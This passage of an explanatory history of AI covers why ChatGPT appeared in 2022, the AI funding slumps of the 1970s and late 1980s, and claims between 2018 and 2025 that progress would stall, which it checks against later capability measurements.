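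Microsoft permanently withdrew Tay in 2016 after a day of offensive tweets, but in 2023 it kept its Bing chatbot running and limited the length of conversations. The Bing chatbot was useful enough to justify the embarrassment, and ChatGPT's popularity had shown how many people wanted such a product.

### Did only the interface change?

Many people concluded that the ability had existed since GPT-3 but that nobody had put it in a chat window. OpenAI's staff encouraged this view. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, they describe ChatGPT as a more polished version of two-year-old technology. "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance," said Liam Fedus, who worked on it.

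The history of paid access partly supports them. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, at first only to people from a waiting list, and opened it to nearly everyone in November 2021. Users could type into a web page called the Playground, where InstructGPT models became the standard in January 2022. For the ten months before ChatGPT, almost anyone could have typed a request there and received an answer from a tuned model, but few people apart from developers did. The Playground had a menu of model names, several technical settings and an empty box, and users paid by the token once a small free credit ran out.

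However, a free chat window was not enough to make a weaker model popular. In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3 online for Americans. It was free, could search the web, and had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3. Journalists reported its odd and offensive remarks for a few days, and then most people forgot about it. Meta had trained it for conversation, but it was far less useful for practical requests. Schulman similarly considered Meena and LaMDA good at chat and at playing characters, but not at tasks such as reorganising someone's code.

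Ouyang and colleagues' experiments offer a more direct test. If GPT-3 had lacked only a convenient interface, a well-written prompt should have made it as good as InstructGPT. Two of the researchers competed to find the introductory text that best made GPT-3 follow requests, spending an hour each. GPT-3 did better with the winning text, but the contractors still preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. A chat window can add such a text to every conversation without the user noticing, so a good interface could have achieved roughly this much in 2020, but the rest of the improvement required tuning.

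The underlying model had also improved. By METR's measure, GPT-3.5 could do tasks more than three times as long as GPT-3 could, which matters to someone who wants working code.

The claim about the interface is much closer to the truth for November 2022 than for 2020. Two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022), it also learned from human ratings and handled more complex instructions than earlier models. Schulman told Patel that adding a chat window to a model of this kind would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT, although the model was worse at facts and at recognising its own limits. He thought an outside company that could fine-tune GPT-3.5 might also have come close, but only after several rounds of people correcting the model's answers.

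### Could it have appeared in 2020?

OpenAI had most of what it needed to build a chat assistant by the end of 2020. It had GPT-3, which it later trained further to make InstructGPT. Its researchers had already used the same method, training on human ratings, to improve text summaries in 2019 and 2020. The extra training cost little compared with training GPT-3.

OpenAI did not at first have the user requests it needed to train InstructGPT. Most of the requests in the InstructGPT data came from people using early versions of the model in the Playground. Users of the original GPT-3 seldom wrote plain instructions, because it didn't follow them well, so OpenAI had to start by asking contractors to invent some. Although the two years of paid access were a delay, they therefore also showed OpenAI what people wanted and supplied examples to train on.

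A company in OpenAI's position could probably have released a tuned chat assistant in 2021, a year or more before ChatGPT. It would have been worse at programming than ChatGPT and more likely to make things up. It would have lost the beginning of a conversation after about 1,500 words because of GPT-3's short input. It would also have cost more to offer for free. OpenAI charged 6 cents per 1,000 tokens for its largest model until September 2022, when it cut the price to 2 cents. Nobody can know whether the assistant would have caught on, but BlenderBot 3's reception is a reason for doubt.

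In a later interview, Schulman suggested a much earlier date. TeamDay's summary of it, *John Schulman*, quotes him as saying that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. DeepMind had enough chips for this in 2017, when it trained AlphaGo Zero, but hardly anyone then had a good reason to use so many on predicting text. Schulman told Patel that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him in 2019, and that he moved his team to language models only after seeing GPT-3.

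## The slumps of the 1970s and late 1980s

The idea of an AI winter comes from two earlier slumps, both of which followed promises that researchers could not keep. In the 1970s the British and American governments withdrew money from some laboratories and subjects, although the field as a whole probably grew. The slump that began in the late 1980s ruined a young industry and lasted more than a decade.

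### The early predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected a machine it was funding to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects several such predictions, including one by Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

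Later writers have made some of these predictions sound bolder than they were. Muehlhauser (2016) read the originals for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder. Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines could do any work a person can do. But in the same text he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The same article described a robot as fit to explore the moon, though the robot could barely manage a straight corridor.

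A 1972 survey is better evidence of what researchers believed, and it shows that they disagreed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

### Translation, perceptrons and the Lighthill report

Machine translation was the first field to lose its American funding, after a scientific panel known as ALPAC found in 1966 that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people. The US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation, mainly in the hope of reading Russian documents.

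Neural networks suffered the next setback. Frank Rosenblatt built the **perceptron**, an early neural network, with Navy money in the late 1950s. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. It multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and gave a signal if the total exceeded a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of adjustable weights cannot learn certain patterns, however long it trains.

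A simple example is a network that should signal when exactly one of two lamps is on. Call the lamps' weights a and b and the threshold t. The network must signal when either lamp is on alone, so a and b must each be greater than t, and their sum must be greater than 2t. It must not signal when both lamps are off, so t can't be negative, and 2t is at least t. With both lamps on, a + b is therefore above the threshold, and the network signals when it shouldn't.

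Extra layers remove this limit, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train them. Funding for neural networks fell to almost nothing, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Minsky and Papert's proof was correct, but it applied only to the simplest version of the technique later used to build AlphaGo and ChatGPT.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI as an outsider. Lighthill (1972) wrote in the *Lighthill Report* that he would show how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found his expenses claim in the archives, which covered 39 working days and came to £491.40.

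Lighthill supported research on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain. He opposed the ambitious work that was supposed to connect the two, such as building general-purpose robots. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a robot can choose among 10 actions at every step, there are 10 billion possible 10-step plans. A computer ten times as fast can plan only one step further. Lighthill was right about the methods of the time. The problem remained in Go decades later, and AlphaGo reduced it by using a network trained to pick out plausible moves.

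The review was less independent than it appeared. Agar shows that the council had steered Lighthill at the outset. Haigh goes further, writing that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in Britain. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. In 1982 Lighthill maintained that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish, but two other reviewers had just recommended a "significant upgrading" of its staff and facilities.

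### American military money

In the United States, most of the money for AI came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which funds research for the military. During the 1960s, the agency attached few conditions to its funding. MIT's largest computing project, for example, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing.

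In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the military to research with a "direct and apparent" use. ARPA's managers began asking for interim reports and tangible results. A committee of AI researchers reviewing the agency's programme raised some of the same questions as Lighthill, and money moved away from robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had invested heavily in robots.

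The clearest case of a funding cut was in speech recognition. In 1971 ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to developing systems that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. A system from Carnegie Mellon University came close to the goals and may have met them. But the agency and the researchers had not agreed in advance on how to test the systems, and they argued over the results. ARPA ended the programme without paying for the planned second phase.

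Even so, the National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much". Researchers there mainly lost the freedom to choose their own problems.

### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh's main evidence against a first winter is the growth of SIGART, the AI interest group within a larger society of computer scientists. SIGART's membership doubled between 1969 and 1973, then nearly tripled by 1978. The society as a whole grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978, so AI was growing faster than the discipline. Almost 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Nils Nilsson, who worked at SRI and wrote a history of the field, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

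Haigh suspects that the story of a general winter comes from the few laboratories that ARPA had favoured, whose members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, he accepted that these laboratories went through a funding "frost" but denied that the field was in crisis.

The standard account is still right about several things. The British cuts were severe, and membership figures from a mostly American society don't show otherwise. Research on translation and neural networks lost nearly all its American funding. Researchers also lowered their ambitions, and Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might achieve soon. The word "winter" therefore fits Britain and certain lines of research, but Haigh seems right that it doesn't fit the whole field in the 1970s.

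### How an expert system works

In the late 1970s, AI researchers turned to **expert systems**, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. An expert system has two parts, a collection of rules and an inference engine, which is the software that decides which rules apply. Suppose a computer manufacturer wants to check that customers have ordered all the parts they need. Three of its rules might be:

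1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If the order includes more circuit boards than the cabinet can hold, add a second cabinet.
3. If there is a second cabinet without a power supply, add one.

A customer orders a disk drive for a computer whose cabinet is already full. Rule 1 applies, so the program adds a controller. The controller is a circuit board and doesn't fit, so rule 2 applies and the program adds a cabinet. Rule 3 then gives the cabinet a power supply. No further rule applies, so the program stops. It can print the rules it used, so an engineer can see why the order grew.

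MYCIN, one of the first expert systems, diagnosed bacterial infections at Stanford in the 1970s. It used about 600 rules and was right in 69% of a set of test cases, according to Defense Media Network. Its developers also produced a version without the medical rules, to which other people could add rules for their own subjects. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts, wrote down rules, ran test cases and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it.

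The usual example of commercial success was XCON, which configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer manufacturer. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

### Why the rules were expensive to maintain

If the manufacturer in the example introduces a disk drive with a built-in controller, Rule 1 will add an unnecessary part, which may lead the program to add a cabinet and a power supply. Someone has to notice the mistake, find its cause, write an exception and check that the exception doesn't disturb other rules. A system with 480 rules has about 115,000 pairs of rules that could affect each other, and DEC's products changed constantly.

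By 1989, DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Companies had bought expert systems that were supposed to replace scarce experts, but maintaining the software required AI specialists, who were also scarce. The boom had raised these specialists' wages, so few firms could afford a maintenance staff like DEC's.

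The programs were also brittle, failing on cases slightly outside their rules. Mitchell attributes this to knowledge that experts use unconsciously and so never mention in interviews.

### The boom and the warning of 1984

The weaknesses were not obvious at first, and funding grew quickly. In the early 1980s Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American researchers presented it as a threat to the US computer industry. In 1983 DARPA responded with Strategic Computing, a ten-year, $1 billion programme whose goals included a self-driving vehicle for the army. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $252 million in 1986. Companies were spending over $1 billion a year on AI by 1985.

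*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel discussion that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held in 1984 on what might go wrong for the field. Drew McDermott of Yale University asked the audience to imagine that in five years Strategic Computing had collapsed because its vehicles failed to drive. In this scenario, the start-ups had also all failed, nobody could get money for AI, and researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects. McDermott said that some people already called this the "AI Winter", but that he didn't think it was very likely.

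The panellists disagreed about whether disappointment would lead to cuts. Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried about large companies, which were staffing AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject. He expected their presidents to complain to senior defence officials when the groups produced too little. John McDermott, the Carnegie Mellon professor who had designed XCON, doubted this. He thought customers who expected too much would become better informed and keep paying as long as some systems were useful. DARPA's representative, Ron Ohlander, predicted a shake-out among companies but expected government funding to continue.

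Drew McDermott's scenario proved roughly correct. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. The Fifth Generation project ended without reaching its original goals, and many start-ups failed. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

### The end of the Lisp machine

The hardware part of the industry collapsed first. Most American AI researchers wrote programs in Lisp, a language from 1958 that is well suited to lists of symbols and manages the computer's memory automatically. Ordinary computers ran large Lisp programs slowly, so two companies that grew out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp.

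Meanwhile, general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others were selling to engineers in far larger numbers than Lisp machines, and improving quickly. By 1987 they could run Lisp well enough that few customers had a reason to buy a specialized machine, and a market worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within about a year.

On its own, this is weak evidence about the state of AI, since customers could run the same programs on cheaper computers. But the software market shrank too, when cheaper hardware should have increased sales if expert systems were as useful as their sellers claimed. Haigh compares it with the market for relational databases, another ambitious academic idea that start-ups brought to companies at about the same time. The database companies, including Oracle, thrived. Many firms could use a database without the team of rare specialists that an expert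 system usually needed.

Government funding for AI declined later than the industry did. Federal funding for AI research rose slightly in 1988, to $274 million, before DARPA shifted its focus to supercomputers for tasks such as weather prediction. DARPA's budget for basic research in information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

Haigh accepts this slump as a real AI winter. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, he reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. In South Korea, however, funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

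### Research during the winter

While attendance fell, researchers developed much of what later AI depends on. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, a way to calculate how much each weight in a multilayer network contributed to an error. The method removed the obstacle that had held back neural networks since the 1960s. By 1996 banks could buy machines that used neural networks to read handwritten numbers on cheques.

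Other researchers replaced hand-written rules with statistics. In 1988 Judea Pearl of the University of California published a book on reasoning with probabilities, which let programs revise how likely a statement was as evidence arrived, instead of treating it as either true or false. At IBM, Frederick Jelinek's team trained speech recognition systems on large amounts of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from a lawsuit against the company. The systems learned which words tend to follow which, much as later language models did. In 1984 IBM's system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence.

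The speech programme that ARPA ended in the 1970s also led to a useful product. Two of its graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker, had relied on statistics while most of their colleagues tried to program in knowledge of language. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and won DARPA contracts from 1986. In 1997 the company released dictation software for home computers that could keep up with normal speech and had a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The National Research Council traces this software directly to the Bakers' work of 1971 to 1975.

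Some of the apparent decline was a change of name. IBM did not consider Jelinek's work to be AI, and most neural network researchers preferred terms such as "machine learning". The number of American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though patent rules for software had also become more generous. But renaming doesn't explain why grants became harder to get or why the start-ups failed.

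### The hype cycle as a theory

Many people see these slumps as examples of a general pattern. Gartner, an American research and consulting company, has published a "hype cycle" since 1995. In it, expectations of a new technology rise to a peak after an early breakthrough, then fall into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, until the technology reaches a "plateau of productivity". Gartner uses "plateau" to mean stable, widespread use, not stalled progress.

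Gartner's own charts give the theory little support. The investor Michael Mullany compared the editions from 2000 to 2016 in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful moved through the stages roughly as the curve predicts, and over 50 appeared for a single year. In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. These numbers are rough, because placing a technology on the curve is a matter of judgement, but in both analyses most technologies did not follow the full cycle.

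The curve also doesn't specify how long each phase lasts. A trough could last one year or about thirteen, as the fall in AI conference attendance did. Anyone can call disappointment in a technology a trough, but they can't use the theory to predict whether a recovery will follow.

AI is a poor example of the hype cycle, which describes a single technology, because "artificial intelligence" is a name for a changing set of methods. Expert systems never regained their prestige, although similar rules survived in ordinary business software. The next boom came from neural networks and statistics, which most leading AI researchers of the early 1980s had ignored.

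### Why researchers keep overestimating

Mitchell offers a psychological explanation for the repeated optimism. She describes four mistaken assumptions:

- **Success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence.** She quotes a comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards landing on the moon.
- **Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines.** Walking along a crowded pavement feels effortless because evolution has given people the necessary skills, whereas chess feels hard.
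- **Human words describe what programs do.** If a researcher calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND", people may believe that it understands. Names such as "reading comprehension" for a benchmark have the same effect.
- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Researchers may underestimate how much people's thinking depends on having a body.

The second assumption helps explain the failed promises about driverless cars, since most drivers can predict a pedestrian's behavior without thinking. The third fits the 2018 headlines about computers that could read better than people.

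Mitchell's account fits language models less well. She cites GPT-3 as a program that people wrongly called a step towards general intelligence, and she lists conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected. Less than two years later, GPT-3's developers released ChatGPT, which built on that work. The first assumption is wrong in many cases, but nobody can identify those cases in advance just by seeing that a program's abilities are narrow. A model that had learned only from text also gained many abilities without a body.

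Mitchell set out to explain overconfidence, so she says little about why people underestimate progress, as many experts did with Go and language benchmarks between 2016 and 2022. Overconfidence alone also doesn't determine when a winter comes. Simon and Minsky made their boldest predictions years before the cuts of the 1970s, which also depended on the Vietnam War and on a British council's dispute with one laboratory.

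### The years 2016 to 2022 compared with the slumps

| | 1970s | From the late 1980s | 2016 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Britain cut deeply, while money for the leading American laboratories barely fell | Start-ups lost their investors, and grants became harder to get | Growth in private investment nearly stopped in 2019 and 2020, but the total stayed around $40 billion a year |
| People | SIGART's membership nearly tripled from 1973 to 1978 | Conference attendance fell from 1986 until about 1999 | Attendance at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from about 6,000 in 2016 to about 13,000 in 2019 |
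| Research output | Seven AI textbooks appeared from 1971 to 1977 | AI-related patents rose about ninefold from 1985 to 1996 | The AI Index counted more than 240,000 publications in 2022, up from about 88,000 in 2010 |

The measures differ from column to column, so the table can show only the direction of change. By these measures, the years after AlphaGo were not a winter. They look most like Haigh's description of the 1970s, when the field grew but had trouble in a few prominent places. The driverless car companies that closed or changed hands between 2020 and 2022 are the nearest equivalent to the failed start-ups of the late 1980s, but their difficulties did not spread to research on language or images.

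The source of the money had also changed. Haigh thinks early AI was vulnerable because it depended on a handful of government sponsors, needed expensive computers and had few products to sell. DeepMind and OpenAI also needed expensive computers and relied on a few backers, but those backers included Google and Microsoft, which could pay for research out of large profits. Google was also already using language models in its search engine.

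The mood among researchers was harder to distinguish from that of the 1980s. In December 2019, the blog post *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* republished parts of the 1984 transcript because they described how many AI researchers felt at the time. Earlier that month, about 13,000 people had attended NeurIPS in Vancouver.

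## Plateaus announced since 2018

In December 2019, Facebook's head of AI said in an interview that the field was going to hit a wall. Several other well-informed people made similar claims between 2018 and 2022. Most of them had identified a real obstacle, but the general slowdown they expected did not happen. More such claims appeared in late 2024 and 2025, when better measurements were available to test them.

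### Two warnings from 2018

In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". He illustrated the main weakness with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to repeat binary numbers. The training examples were all even, so they ended in 0. Given 1111 (15), a network output 1110 (14). Marcus concluded that networks can handle cases between their training examples but fail on cases outside them. He expected this to matter most in language, because people constantly say things that nobody has said before.

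Some of his claims were testable. He doubted that deep learning could do much to answer common-sense questions, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. He also warned that if driverless cars disappointed, the whole field's popularity and funding could fall sharply. He proposed harder tests, including an eighth-grade science exam, as a better measure of progress.

In *AI winter is well on its way* (May 2018), the researcher Filip Piekniewski argued that OpenAI's graph of training compute showed the opposite of what OpenAI intended. He said that image classifiers had stopped improving much, even with up to 100 times AlexNet's compute, and that the largest runs on the graph were game-playing programs, which used most of their compute to generate their own data. He therefore thought that extra compute helped little without far more data, "which are in practice only available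 in simulated game environments".

Piekniewski also pointed to the fatal Uber crash and to Nvidia's test car, which could not drive ten miles without a human taking over. He counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, and took their fall from 0.80 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in early 2018 as a sign of fading enthusiasm. He gave no date for the AI winter, which made his forecast impossible to disprove. He compared the winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come at some point, but added that it would perhaps come "sooner rather than later".

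### Money and an AI autumn

In July 2019, Jérôme Pesenti of Facebook said that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019). As an example of a cheaper approach, VentureBeat cited a new poker program, built partly by Facebook's researchers, that had cost $150 to train. In December, Pesenti told Will Knight of Wired that the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold each year. He said an experiment might now cost seven figures but would never cost nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that".

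In the same interview, Pesenti said that the field was "still progressing pretty fast" and mentioned recent gains in language. The press paid more attention to his remark about a wall. Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* attributed the claim in its headline to him and added that AI "may be reaching its ceiling".

The Economist published a series on the limits of AI in June 2020, about two weeks after OpenAI described GPT-3. In *Artificial intelligence and its limits*, Tim Cross (2020) reported that managers found AI hard to introduce, and that 40% of European AI start-ups in one survey did not seem to use any. He expected chatbots to be of limited use because they only appeared to understand, and thought driverless cars might never arrive. He thought these limits would hold "without another breakthrough". But he considered a full AI winter unlikely because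 billions of people already used AI in their phones and internet services.

*The future. Humans will add to AI's limitations* (2020), the closing article in a series by The Economist, also predicted slower progress without an AI winter. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a technology blogger who summarised the series, compares this "AI autumn" to the computer industry's few-year downturn after the dot-com bubble.

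### The wall of 2022

Marcus returned to the subject in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), this time criticizing scaling. He pointed out that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever, and that they describe how well a model predicts words, which is different from understanding. Recent studies had found that larger models improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, so he thought the field might already be close to diminishing returns.

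Marcus's best-known example came from tests of GPT-3 he had run with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They described a thirsty person who accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and let GPT-3 continue the story. It had the person drink the mixture and added, "You are now dead." Marcus also cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, where a program built on explicit rules outscored the best neural network by three to one. He wanted researchers to combine explicit rules with neural networks.

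| Date | Testable claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Marcus: if driverless cars disappoint, AI could face a sharp downturn | The cars disappointed. Growth in investment nearly stopped for two years, then investment doubled in 2021 |
| May 2018 | Piekniewski: more compute buys little without more data, and only game simulators can supply it | Right about needing data, wrong about where to find it |
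| May 2018 | Piekniewski: a winter is coming | None in more than eight years |
| December 2019 | Pesenti: nobody can afford an experiment costing nine figures | OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, according to Altman, and finished training it in August 2022 |
| June 2020 | Cross: chatbots' lack of understanding will limit their usefulness | ChatGPT became one of the most widely used products in the world |
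| June 2020 | Cross: another full winter is unlikely | Correct |
| March 2022 | Marcus: scaling may already be near diminishing returns | Chinchilla appeared the same month, ChatGPT eight months later and GPT-4 after a year |

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. The essay does argue this, and nobody has refuted it, because companies added other methods long before exhausting scaling. But Marcus also wrote in it that returns might already be diminishing, and readers in 2022 who took that as a forecast for the next few years would have been badly wrong.

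### Where the arguments failed

Both critics of 2018 were thinking mainly of data that people had to label or a simulator had to generate. A language model can learn from ordinary text without either, because it is trained to predict the next word, and the text already contains the right answer. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, more than 200,000 times the number of labelled photographs in ImageNet's training set. With that much text, far fewer requests fall outside a model's examples. This doesn't refute Marcus's experiment with even numbers, but it made the weakness it showed much less important in practice.

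Piekniewski was right that compute needs data, as DeepMind showed in 2022 when Chinchilla beat a larger model by training on more text. He was also right about the game-playing programs. But one of the largest training runs on OpenAI's graph was Google's translation system, which had learned from text written by people. Piekniewski mentioned the system only to say that Google's translations were still poor.

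Both men had considered the solution, which was to train networks by having them predict their input. Marcus discussed networks that learn without labels by predicting the next frame of a video, but thought this would leave the main problems unsolved. Piekniewski proposed training networks to predict everything they perceive, with images and driving in mind. A few weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-1, which had learned by predicting text.

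In September 2019 the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, announced that its program had taken the eighth-grade science exam Marcus had discussed and answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams. The improvement came largely from language models like BERT.

Pesenti was wrong about how much companies would spend. Seven figures was a reasonable limit for a research experiment that might lead nowhere. But a month after his interview with Knight, OpenAI published its scaling law, which gave companies a way to estimate how much better a larger model would be, and ChatGPT's success later showed that such a model could earn money. By 2024, a leading model normally cost nine figures.

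The Economist's condition, that AI needed another breakthrough, was sensible, but researchers had already published one. Few people could have recognised this in June 2020, when GPT-3 still scored far below the best specialised models on many tests and OpenAI was only beginning to give outside developers access to it.

### What the critics got right

Driverless cars and medical AI arrived years late, as all of these critics expected or had already noticed. Marcus was also right that larger models did not automatically become more truthful. OpenAI needed instruction tuning to halve how often GPT-3 added unsupported information to summaries and similar texts.

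Pesenti's more careful prediction of July 2019 has held up well. He expected companies to keep using more compute, but thought growth would slow because nobody could keep up with "10 times a year". In 2022 CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, also argued that growth would slow, because of the cost of training and the limited supply of chips, and thought the slowdown might have begun. Training compute for the leading language models has since grown about fivefold a year, which is well below the rate OpenAI measured in 2018 but was still enough for rapid progress.

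Marcus's preference for combining neural networks with explicit rules has some support too. AlphaProof uses a conventional program to check its proofs, and chat assistants run ordinary software to do arithmetic or look up facts. But these systems rely on neural networks much more than Marcus expected in 2018.

### The disappointing models of 2024

*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, a November 2024 Bloomberg report published by NDTV, relied on people inside the companies. OpenAI's new model, Orion, was a smaller step up from its existing models than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5, and did badly on programming questions that it had not trained on. Google's next Gemini model fell short of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better than its predecessor on tests, but by less than it should have given its size and cost.

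The main explanation was a shortage of good new text. Companies had already used much of the public internet, and paying experts to write more was slow and expensive. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain. A month later, Bloomberg Businessweek's *AI Giants Seek New Tactics Now That ‘Low-Hanging Fruit’ Is Gone* (2024) reported that the pace of development had come under threat before ChatGPT had been out for two years.

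These reports were better evidence than the announcements of 2018, because they came from people who had seen the results of very expensive training runs. But they concerned pretraining, and the Bloomberg report also described another way to improve models. In September 2024 OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a reasoning model. A shortage of text limits such models less, because they also learn by solving problems.

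### A measure of ability since 2022

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, which helps when old tests become too easy and new models take different ones. Epoch AI explains the principle for a similar index of maths tests. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, this is the formula behind InstructGPT's reward model, with the question in place of the second answer. Epoch AI estimates the abilities and difficulties together, from all the results at once, so two models can have comparable scores even if they took partly different tests. It then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

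| OpenAI model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

Orion, released as GPT-4.5, scored about 7 points above the newest version of GPT-4o. That is roughly GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, so the index scores don't support the insiders' impression, though they don't rule it out either, because the margins of error for the older models are more than ten points wide. But o1 had scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5 two months earlier, and in April 2025 OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5, so building a larger model had become a worse use of money than the alternatives.

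The reports of autumn 2024 described a real problem with one method, but measured ability was rising faster than before. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, began growing about 40% faster in October 2024.

A sudden change in a trend can be an illusion, because a flexible curve will fit almost any past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this by fitting eight kinds of curve to only the early results, comparing how well each predicted the next six months, then adding one more result and repeating the test. On three of four measures, curves that sped up predicted better than a single straight line. The best fit used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with the reasoning models improving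 two to three times as fast after an initial jump.

The three measures that sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming, two areas that companies chose to work on and in which a computer can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to write working code for an unusual problem, without outside tools. Its scores rose at a steady rate, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. Progress in areas such as writing or legal advice may have been slower than the index suggests.

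### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Altman had encouraged high expectations. Many users found it only slightly better than the models they already had, and some missed the friendlier tone of GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o at the launch, but restored it for paying customers within days. A fault in the software that chose between a quick answer and a slower one made GPT-5 seem worse on its first day. In the New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI did not get much better than this.

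GPT-5's score was 24 points higher than GPT-4's, more than three times GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. But OpenAI had released several models in between, and o3-pro, which came out in June, was only about one point behind GPT-5. People who had followed every release therefore saw a small improvement, although the name had led them to expect the whole gain over GPT-4 at once.

By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had gained another two points and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154. Both gains were modest for a span of a few months, but neither suggests that progress had stopped. Disappointment with a product launch is therefore weak evidence about the rate of progress.

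### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

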